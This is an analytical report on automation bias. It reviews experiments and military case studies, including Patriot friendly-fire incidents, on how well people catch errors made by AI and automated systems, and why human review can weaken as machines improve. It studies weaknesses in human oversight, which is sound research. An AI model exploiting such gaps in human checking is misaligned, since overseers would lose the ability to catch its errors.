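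The participants got 73.5% of the statements right, and would have got 73.3% right by copying the AI. The scores are close because the participants did better than the AI in some cases and worse in others. When the AI rated a statement 50%, which is no help, they were right 62% of the time. When the rating was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI.

In a later stage, with different participants, one version of the AI showed the same 81% rating for every statement it classified as likely to be true. People were right on 78% of these statements, but would have been right on 81% if they had always agreed with the AI. For every 100 such statements, they must therefore have rejected three more correct answers than wrong ones. For example, if they caught 8 of the AI's 19 errors, they also rejected 11 correct answers.

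The residual error rate leaves out those 11 spoiled answers, so the final error rate here is the residual error rate plus the correct outputs that people overruled, as a share of all outputs. The MIT study measures only the final error rate, so we can't calculate the catch rate from it.

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain about it than when the AI rated it 50%. Across all statements, people who saw the AI's ratings spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each, compared with 48.3 seconds for those who didn't. The reduced effort did little harm to their own judgment. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right if they had put in the same effort but not seen the AI's rating. Seeing the ratings lowered this figure by 0.1 percentage points overall and by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 25%, although the second estimate is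 imprecise.

The participants checked less and lost little by it, unlike the recruiters. The amount of effort saved may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the participants knew how far to trust each answer. The researchers told them that the ratings were calibrated, then tested whether they had understood, so a clean record was unlikely to make them trust the machine too much. An analyst whose software labels a truck as a launcher without a reliable probability lacks that information.

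The participants' main mistake was overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people would have been 2.2 points more accurate if they had combined their own information with the AI's in the best possible way. Correcting their overconfidence in their own information would have added 1.7 of those points, and correcting their underuse of the AI's information only 0.1. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that professional radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, trained analysts might behave more like the radiologists.

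### Letting the AI decide when it is sure

These results led the MIT researchers to a policy in which the AI alone decides the cases where it is confident, meaning those it rates below 33% or above 69%, and people decide the rest with its rating in front of them. In the second stage, people working without the AI got 68.9% of the statements right, people who saw its rating on every statement got 72.3%, and the AI alone got 73.3%. Under the policy, 74.9% were judged correctly, and participants spent less than half as much time as they would have reviewing every statement.

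The AI's ratings were almost no help on the cases that people decided. When people handled the uncertain cases without seeing a rating for the individual statement, they and the AI together still scored 74.7%. The gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with a stronger AI, without running new experiments with people. They applied the measured relationship between the AI's stated confidence and people's accuracy to the ratings that other systems gave to 5,000 of the statements. GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading model in mid-2026. The table shows the share of wrong answers when the AI decides alone and when people see its rating and decide every case.

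| AI system | AI alone | People review every answer | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 32.5% | 30.1% | 2.4 points fewer errors |
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 26.7% | 25.9% | 0.8 points fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without web search | 19.6% | 21.7% | 2.1 points more errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 13.6% | 17.0% | 3.4 points more errors |

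A better AI brings fewer errors in both columns, so the total does not rise. But human review goes from helping to hurting somewhere between an AI error rate of 27% and one of 20%. With the strongest system, it would raise the error rate from 13.6% to 17%. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% when GPT-4o was the AI. Their help would improve on the AI alone by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3.

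The exact crossover point won't carry over to intelligence work. The participants were members of the public who got 68.9% of the trivia questions right on their own. An experienced imagery analyst looking for launchers is presumably far more accurate than that, so she would keep improving the result up to a much higher level of machine accuracy.

The estimate also assumes that people respond only to the probability on the screen, whichever system produced it. The researchers tested this by predicting how people would do under five policies, and their predictions came within 1.6 points of the results. The largest miss was for people with no AI ratings, who did better than predicted. The test is respectable, but it used the same AI throughout and lasted 40 statements, so it can't show how people would treat a system they had watched being right for months.

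The answer key also contained errors. The researchers examined 20 of the statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the key, and in 12 the key was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion held for all of the system's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5% instead of 13.6%, though a sample of 20 is too small to be sure. Some of the people's apparent errors would be correct answers too. As an AI improves, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Intelligence agencies would find it even harder to establish the right answers, because they often learn the truth about a foreign base years later or not at all.

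An agency would struggle to copy the policy for the same reason. Calibrating the AI's ratings requires a large set of past cases that have known answers and resemble future ones. An opponent who hides launchers will try to produce cases in which the software is confident and wrong. Under the policy, no analyst looks at those cases, so none of the errors are caught. The MIT policy also treats all mistakes as equally serious. An agency that considers a missed launcher a hundred times worse than a false alarm should let the software dismiss an image only when the chance of a launcher is very small, and send the rest to an analyst. The researchers' method allows for such goals, but the thresholds of 33% and 69% would have to change.

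### Reviewers who make a good machine worse

The MIT projection is an example of a wider finding that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey in an IEEE journal about why very reliable decision aids often produce disappointing results. It lists examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews. In one of the medical studies, experienced radiologists diagnosed lung cancer from scans with about 60% accuracy, and the AI reached 80%.

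In-Mind attributes this to people's wish to contribute, their tendency to underestimate the AI, and their greater trust in human judgment. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis feels wrong just approving the software's answer, so she changes some answers. When the AI is very accurate, most of the answers she could change are already right. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5 of 100 scans. A reviewer who corrects 3 of those errors (a 60% catch rate) but also overrules 4 of the 95 correct answers ends up with 6 errors, one more than the AI alone.

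This is the opposite of automation bias, and both can occur in the same team. The radiologist might defer to the AI on two scans where it was wrong and overrule it on four where it was right. An observer might conclude that she was too sceptical or too trusting, depending on which of these errors they saw. Telling her to trust the AI more would fix the four errors but probably lead her to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

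People working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still improve as the AI improves. In the MIT projection, people with the strongest AI make more errors than it would make alone, but about a third fewer than people with GPT-4o. An agency that switched from GPT-4o to the strongest AI would see its error rate fall, a worthwhile improvement, but might never notice that its reviewers had begun to add errors.

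*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) found that people on the whole used a machine's advice sensibly, with neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. Participants played an online game in which they chose where to drill for oil, with advice of varying accuracy. They scored better with the advice, and the gain depended on how accurate it was. They may have avoided the misuse found in other studies because the game quickly showed them the results of their choices, which lets people learn how good the advice is.

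### Short sessions and rare failures

Laboratory sessions are short. The 1993 effect appeared after about 20 minutes, and the median participant in the first stage of the MIT study finished in 44 minutes. Months of clean output might make reviewers much more careless than an hour does, or let them learn where the machine tends to fail. An hour is also too short for anyone to lose a skill, so these experiments can't test Bainbridge's worry.

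Some evidence from real jobs covers longer periods, but it concerns time pressure rather than reliability. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. The same could happen to analysts if their agency gives them less time for each output because the machine has improved.

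Most participants have also been students or members of the public. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 people who were not pilots 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation before testing whether they noticed its malfunctions in a simulated flight. People with so little experience may miss some failures because they don't know what a failure looks like. But experience doesn't seem to protect people. In-Mind cites a study in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in a simulator and another in which radiologists missed cancers when their software did. Like the cockpit study with students, these experiments don't show whether people follow wrong advice more often when it is rare.

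Later studies have confirmed some of the older results and qualified others. The prevalence effect has the strongest support, from Caruso and colleagues' pooled analysis. The claim that complacency appears only when people are busy with several tasks has weaker support. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, mostly diagnostic ones in which the machine's answer was hard to check. In the prescribing experiment, harder tasks and interruptions did not change the number of errors, which surprised the researchers. The evidence that a better AI can lower overall accuracy comes mainly from the study of recruiters, and the MIT study did not reproduce that finding.

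The largest gap concerns machines that are almost always right, because testing them takes so much checking. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a participant who checks 30 of its outputs has a 74% chance of seeing no errors. To tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 50%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 385 errors per group, and therefore about 38,500 outputs. At the 47 seconds that the MIT participants took over each statement, each group would need about 500 hours of checking. If the AI were wrong a quarter of the time, as GPT-4o was in the MIT experiment, about 20 hours per group would be enough.

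## Experiments with military identification tasks

Military training might make people better at judging a machine's advice or quicker to follow it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people use such advice by asking them to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They ran the experiment on the general public in 2022, and three years later they and a colleague ran it on future US Army officers.

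### Friend or enemy

The first experiment had 9,000 participants, 1,000 adults from each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including the United States, China and Russia. Each had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The five practice rounds had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

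After most timed answers, a supposed team member offered advice, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The survey presented the adviser as either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was "still undergoing testing". In about one round in nine, there was no advice and the first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn also chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time, and the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the one still being tested.

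Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to recognise when to question it. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25% in the middle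 and fell to 16% at the highest.

The rise has better support than the fall. Based on the published coefficients, the curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, and more than three quarters of the participants scored below that. The 16% figure is the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody got. For the highest actual score, 0.86, the model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The simple averages peak earlier, at a score of around 0.22, and then decline, so the fall may be real, but the evidence for it comes from few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

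Changing an answer is also not a mistake if the advice is right. Someone who changes a quarter of her answers may be gullible, or may know that she is bad at recognising aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn checked whether the changes were correct for people who had done poorly in practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the changes led to the right answer, and the share rose to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing about AI helps, although people who know more about AI may just have paid more attention to the aircraft.

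### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part, for a few bonus points in a compulsory course (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could always work out the answer.

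| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they are based on different numbers of rounds. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9%, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. The 8.3% comes from a regression that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. A rough check gives a similar result, since 20 out of 258 (half of 516) is 7.8%. The same check for the public gives 143 out of 796, or 18%. The adjusted figures are more useful because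 they show how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

The figures of 44.4% and 45.1% are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion every case in which the advice was right and the participant did not change her answer. Judging by the number of rounds, this seems to include people whose first answer was already right, and who therefore agreed with the AI. If cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, the AI's right advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they accepted the correction in about half of these. By the same calculation, the public accepted about a fifth of such corrections. The cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting good corrections, though the reported figures are almost identical.

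An AI error can also get through without a change of answer if the participant has already made the same mistake. The next table shows what happens to 100 wrong recommendations, again assuming that first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77% right and the public 52%.

| Out of 100 wrong AI recommendations | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer was wrong, and the AI agreed with it | 23 | 48 |
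| First answer was right, but the participant switched to the AI's | 8 | 18 |
| First answer was right, and the participant kept it | 69 | 34 |

By this estimate, the cadets caught 69% of the AI's errors and the public caught 34%. The cadets' better first answers account for 25 points of the 35-point difference, and their greater willingness to stick to those answers accounts for the other 10. The estimate is rough because the timed rounds were harder than practice and the public may have learned from the feedback. If the public had improved to 65% right on their first answers, they would have caught 47% of the errors. Either way, being able to do the task without the AI mattered at least as much as resisting its advice.

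### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably explains why they followed wrong advice less often, but add that they cannot prove this. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and AI, and they can expect to use such systems in combat. The researchers had also considered that officers might defer more than civilians because war requires fast decisions, but their results count against this.

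The comparison is difficult to interpret because the cadets were much better at the task. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, and guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. The regression adjusts for practice scores, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not remove its full effect. It is also odd that young people who had been to university did hardly better than chance on clear pictures with no time limit. Many of them may not have been trying. The cadets were invited by their course director and may have taken the survey more seriously than the public, who answered it for a polling company. People who barely look at the aircraft have little reason to defend their first answer, so differences in effort, rather than lessons about AI, may explain the gap.

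The cadets' knowledge of AI does not explain the gap either. Their average AI background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public, and Kahn and colleagues say that this puts them further along the curve towards a sensible level of trust. But 0.41 is almost exactly the score at which people changed their answers most often on the first experiment's curve. Cadets should therefore have changed their answers slightly more often than the public, but they did so about half as often. The researchers changed the index slightly between studies, but probably not enough to alter this. The regression also found no detectable effect of AI background on whether people followed wrong advice.

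The three years between the surveys also matter. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the aircraft had not changed and the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is right, but the second is a guess. Many 22-year-olds in 2025 had used chatbots that gave them confident, wrong answers, which might have made civilians more careful too. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at an American academy, and country is not listed among the regression's adjustments. Repeating the survey with American university students would address both problems.

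The researchers also could not compare cadets who had received the training with cadets who had not. Testing new cadets before and after their AI courses would test the effect of the training more directly. The study is decent evidence that these future officers were not unusually deferential to AI, but weak evidence about why.

### A well-tested adviser

Cadets changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5%) than as still undergoing testing (4.6%). Among the matched public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets (6.5% against 6.1%). The ratios between these rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the paper's summary tables show both groups changing their answers about twice as often as its text does. The paper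 does not explain the discrepancy.

Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, and it is sensible to listen more to an adviser with a better record, but doing so also means catching a smaller share of its mistakes. The paper does not report whether the cadets' extra changes followed right or wrong advice. If they were spread evenly, cadets would follow about 6% of the wrong advice from the half-tested adviser and 11% from the well-tested one. Adding the 23% of cases in which their first answer was already wrong, the share of the adviser's errors that got through would rise from about 29% to 34%. The total number of errors would still fall if the well-tested adviser made over about 15% fewer mistakes, and one would hope that extensive testing achieves more than that. A response of this size would therefore weaken the cadets' check on the machine without cancelling the benefit of a better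 one.

The effect may be larger in real work. The cadets could not learn how reliable an adviser was, because they got feedback only in practice and the description could change between rounds. They responded to one sentence about testing, which was misleading because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often. An analyst who has watched a detector perform well for a year has a stronger reason to trust it and may relax much more. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review as showing that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, but the review did not make that comparison.

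Participants also had to answer before they saw the advice, so they had to form their own judgment. The experiment can therefore detect the strong form of automation bias, but its design mostly prevents the weak form, in which people never look at the evidence. An analyst working through a queue of alerts usually sees the machine's label together with the picture, and nobody asks for her own identification first. The cadets' low figures may partly result from the procedure, and if so, having analysts commit to an answer first could help them too.

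Kahn and colleagues point out that they measured only commission errors. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment could not detect omission errors.

### Soldiers, strikes and screens

Two larger experiments used a more realistic system and a decision with higher stakes. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI system that helps choose military targets. They tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral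 damage, and it closed when participants were given more detailed information.

Shereshevsky says that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp an AI's targets. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. One of these matters a lot for oversight. The experiment, as he describes it, compares how willing people were to approve strikes based on AI and on human intelligence, but does not count how many bad recommendations they caught. A soldier could trust the AI less than a human officer and still approve most of its mistaken recommendations. The extra detail made people as willing to act on the AI's information as on an officer's, which is an improvement only if the AI's information is about as good.

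The results differ from those at West Point, where it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The stakes may explain the difference, since misidentifying an aircraft harmed nobody in the cadets' survey scenario, while the Israeli participants had to consider civilian deaths.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some participants had software that labelled the objects on their screens. In fairly simple scenes, where people felt sure of what they saw, the labels made no significant difference. That fits the aircraft experiment, in which people who had done well in practice took less advice. The Australian result is weak evidence about blurred or partly hidden objects,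 for which an analyst most needs a machine's help.

### What officers say about AI

Other research asks serving officers what they think of AI. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending that college and the Naval War College, from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine scenarios about an imaginary war against a major power in which the Army uses a new AI system (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the system's purpose and precision, how much humans controlled it, who regulated it and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

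Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it and when international rules governed it. They trusted it more for collecting intelligence, with an average rating of 0.68, than for carrying out strikes. When Lushenko gave them the same scenario twice, their answers agreed 87% of the time, so the ratings were not careless.

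In an earlier summary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) made the officers sound more cautious, writing that they question the merits of working with AI in a war against a major power. Yet an average of 0.68 is above the middle of the scale, so they seem to have had reservations about AI without rejecting it. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow also surveyed cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues cite that work for the finding that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

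These surveys help show what officers want from AI, but they don't measure how carefully officers check it. It is reasonable to trust a more precise system more, but a rating scale can't show whether an officer who does so would also read fewer of the reports behind its summaries. Officers also trust AI most for intelligence collection, which often happens out of their sight, so they may never notice a missed report or a wrong translation.

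### Working analysts

There seem to be no published experiments that measure how often working intelligence analysts catch a machine's errors, or how that rate changes as the machine improves. Agencies may have run such tests and kept the results secret. In May 2026 Kahn and colleagues described their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its subjects were cadets, who are a stand-in for junior officers but a poor one for analysts with ten years' experience of satellite images. The researchers want similar tests on non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid- and late-career officers.

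In the West Point experiment, the cadets' AI adviser was wrong in about half the rounds, and each cadet saw only ten rounds. Like the laboratory studies, the experiment did not test a machine that is almost always right.

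## The CSET case studies: cars, airliners and air defence

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Lauren Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines accidents involving drivers, pilots and missile crews, whose mistakes can kill people, unlike those of cadets who follow bad advice in a survey. Kahn worked on the West Point study the following year with different colleagues.

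The CSET report sorts the causes of automation bias into three levels, each with a case study. The user level covers a person's experience and their trust in themselves and the system, and its case is Tesla drivers. The design level covers the interface and the feedback it gives, and its case compares Boeing's airliners with Airbus's. The organisational level covers training, procedures and policy, and its case compares the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. Kahn and colleagues exclude time pressure, workload and stress as beyond their scope, although stress is part of their explanation for one of the deadliest accidents.

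The CSET case studies also use a loose definition of automation bias. It includes any over-reliance on a machine, and ignoring contrary evidence is only the severe form. Several of the cases would not qualify under the stricter definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use.

### Cars, airliners and a post office

Tesla's president tested Autopilot shortly before the first fatal US crash involving it, in 2016, and wrote that he had got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The driver who died was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. US regulators later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger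 warnings through a software update, and four months later regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

The president's email clearly describes complacency, though it is only one man's anecdote. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones.

Airbus designs its software to stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing's warns pilots but lets them override it. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after Boeing added software meant to prevent stalls without explaining it well to pilots. The crashes don't seem to be examples of automation bias, because pilots who barely knew about the software could hardly have trusted it too much.

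Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's own actions stalled the plane. The computer correctly warned them of the stall and they did not act, so they were not deferring to the machine. Kahn and colleagues blame human error and a flurry of other alerts that hid what was happening. They also report a concern that Airbus's protective automation had eroded pilots' skills, which is Bainbridge's argument about loss of practice. One crash can't show that pilots who flew by hand more often would have recovered.

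The UK Post Office case fits the strict definition better. The Post Office used a faulty accounting system, and 736 of its sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement. There was substantial evidence that the system was faulty, and hundreds of postmasters were unlikely to have turned to theft. But Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who blames a gross failure of management, and managers can have reasons to defend their software other than trusting it.

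### How Patriot fires

Patriot and AEGIS both use radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft and guide interceptor missiles to them. The radar follows each object as a *track*. Operators or the software classify the track as friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically.

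In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software picks out and ranks threats, and an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the software fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. An operator who trusts a wrong classification can therefore let a mistaken shot happen by authorising it in semi-automatic mode or by not intervening in automatic mode.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the skies are more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against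 Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. By 2002, the Army's field manual had made automatic mode the default.

Kahn and colleagues' description of Patriot's 1991 record as one of consistent success is disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument between the Army, which produced two official studies, and two MIT scientists. Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing* that Patriot failed to stop a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

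The Army nevertheless relied on Patriot more after the war. According to Hawley, it also reduced the crews' training and level of experience. An Army board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. Evaluations measured how well crews performed these routines.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the software had also misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests, but that this information did not reach the operators' training. Crews need to know when a machine tends to fail if they are to be suitably suspicious of it. Developers assumed that crews would make up for such mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could.

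### Three friendly-fire incidents

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The IFF had most likely lost power without the airmen knowing. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

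British investigators found many contributing causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types in use worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq, so a descending jet could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with little idea of what else was in the air. The crew also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used.

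The crew deferred to the machine. The investigators wrote that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Yet little of what the crew could see contradicted the software, so by the strict definition they may have made an error without showing automation bias. The US military's investigation found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

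Accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British summary gives about a minute, enough to watch the track a little longer, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds, in which they could have done little but accept the label.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries kept their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, according to Hawley, but with the software in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing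 the pilot.

The extra human check failed because the director either did not know or had forgotten that his order would amount to permission to fire. His mistake was more confusion about the machine's settings than trust in its judgment, although he also took the false track seriously enough to prepare for it. The Army's board recommended a reprimand, saying that he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight, but Hawley calls this hindsight bias.

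In the third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, taking it for an enemy missile site. The Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. No Patriot operator followed bad advice there, so the incident is not evidence of automation bias among Patriot crews.

Kahn and colleagues stress that in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a misidentified track. This matches the British account of the Tornado incident, in which the crew decided to launch, but not Hawley's account of the F/A-18 incident, in which the batteries were in automatic mode.

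### Rarely wrong, but often wrong when it fired

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

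Patriot shot down 2 friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, but those 2 made up 18% of the 11 engagements in which US units fired. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a tiny chance of misclassifying each one would produce some false alarms. A crew might correctly believe that the software hardly ever misclassified an aircraft as a missile and still be wrong to trust its next alarm. An analyst searching thousands of satellite images for a few launchers faces the same problem, because most of a very accurate detector's alerts can be false if launchers are rare enough.

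The 18% is the share of shots that were wrong, not the share of errors that crews failed to catch. To calculate a catch rate, we would need to know how many other false tracks the crews noticed and declined to shoot at. They would have caught 80% of the dangerous errors if they rejected eight such tracks, and 0% if they rejected none. The published accounts don't include that number.

The board did not blame the accidents on operators alone. It found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information with each other. It also found Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to the conditions of the war. The designers had planned for heavy missile attack, when trusting the software would have been appropriate, but the crews were operating among many friendly aircraft.

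### Did success weaken the check?

Of the CSET cases, Patriot best supports the claim that success leads to weaker checking. The Tesla president's email describes the same process in one driver, but the Patriot record covers a whole organisation over 12 years. Hawley argues that the Army's self-congratulation after 1991 led to complacency, which led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

The order of events supports him. The Army went from forbidding automatic mode to making it the default, and cut crews' training and experience after the apparent success. In 1992 Hawley also wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, and argued with system developers about using Patriot in automatic mode. He says a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley has a stake in the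 story, and we have only his word for that conversation. But he wrote the paper 11 years before the accidents, which makes it better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards.

However, Patriot's main job had shifted from shooting down aircraft to shooting down ballistic missiles, which left operators little time to intervene, so the Army might have made automatic mode the default even if the 1991 record had been mediocre. Nobody measured how carefully crews checked the software before 1991, so there is no baseline for the crews of 2003.

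The operators' trust also had a different source from trust in the complacency experiments. Few of the operators in 2003 can have learned to trust Patriot by watching it in 1991. Their training and their commanders taught them to trust it, so a crew that had never seen the software succeed could still trust it completely.

Patriot had earned its reputation by hitting missiles, but the accidents of 2003 came from mistaking aircraft for missiles. Hawley writes that Patriot's "seeming success" against Scuds emboldened its users, who went on believing that it would not confuse the two. The Army had little evidence that the software had become better at telling them apart, and its own tests suggested that it had not. An agency could make the same mistake if it trusted an AI system to judge whether sources are independent because the system writes good summaries.

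The Patriot case supports the claim that when an organisation believes a machine is successful, it may weaken human checks on it. The case does not show that people check more accurate machines less well, since Patriot's classifications may not have become more accurate. It also does not show that total error rose. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991 and two in 2003, but the software, the missiles and the number of aircraft in the sky also differed.

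### The Vincennes

AEGIS can do much the same as Patriot, including firing without human action, but the Navy prefers to rely on its sailors. Several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told them to send other aircraft to look at a contact that gave no reply, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short.

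On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew reported it as military and descending before the ship fired.

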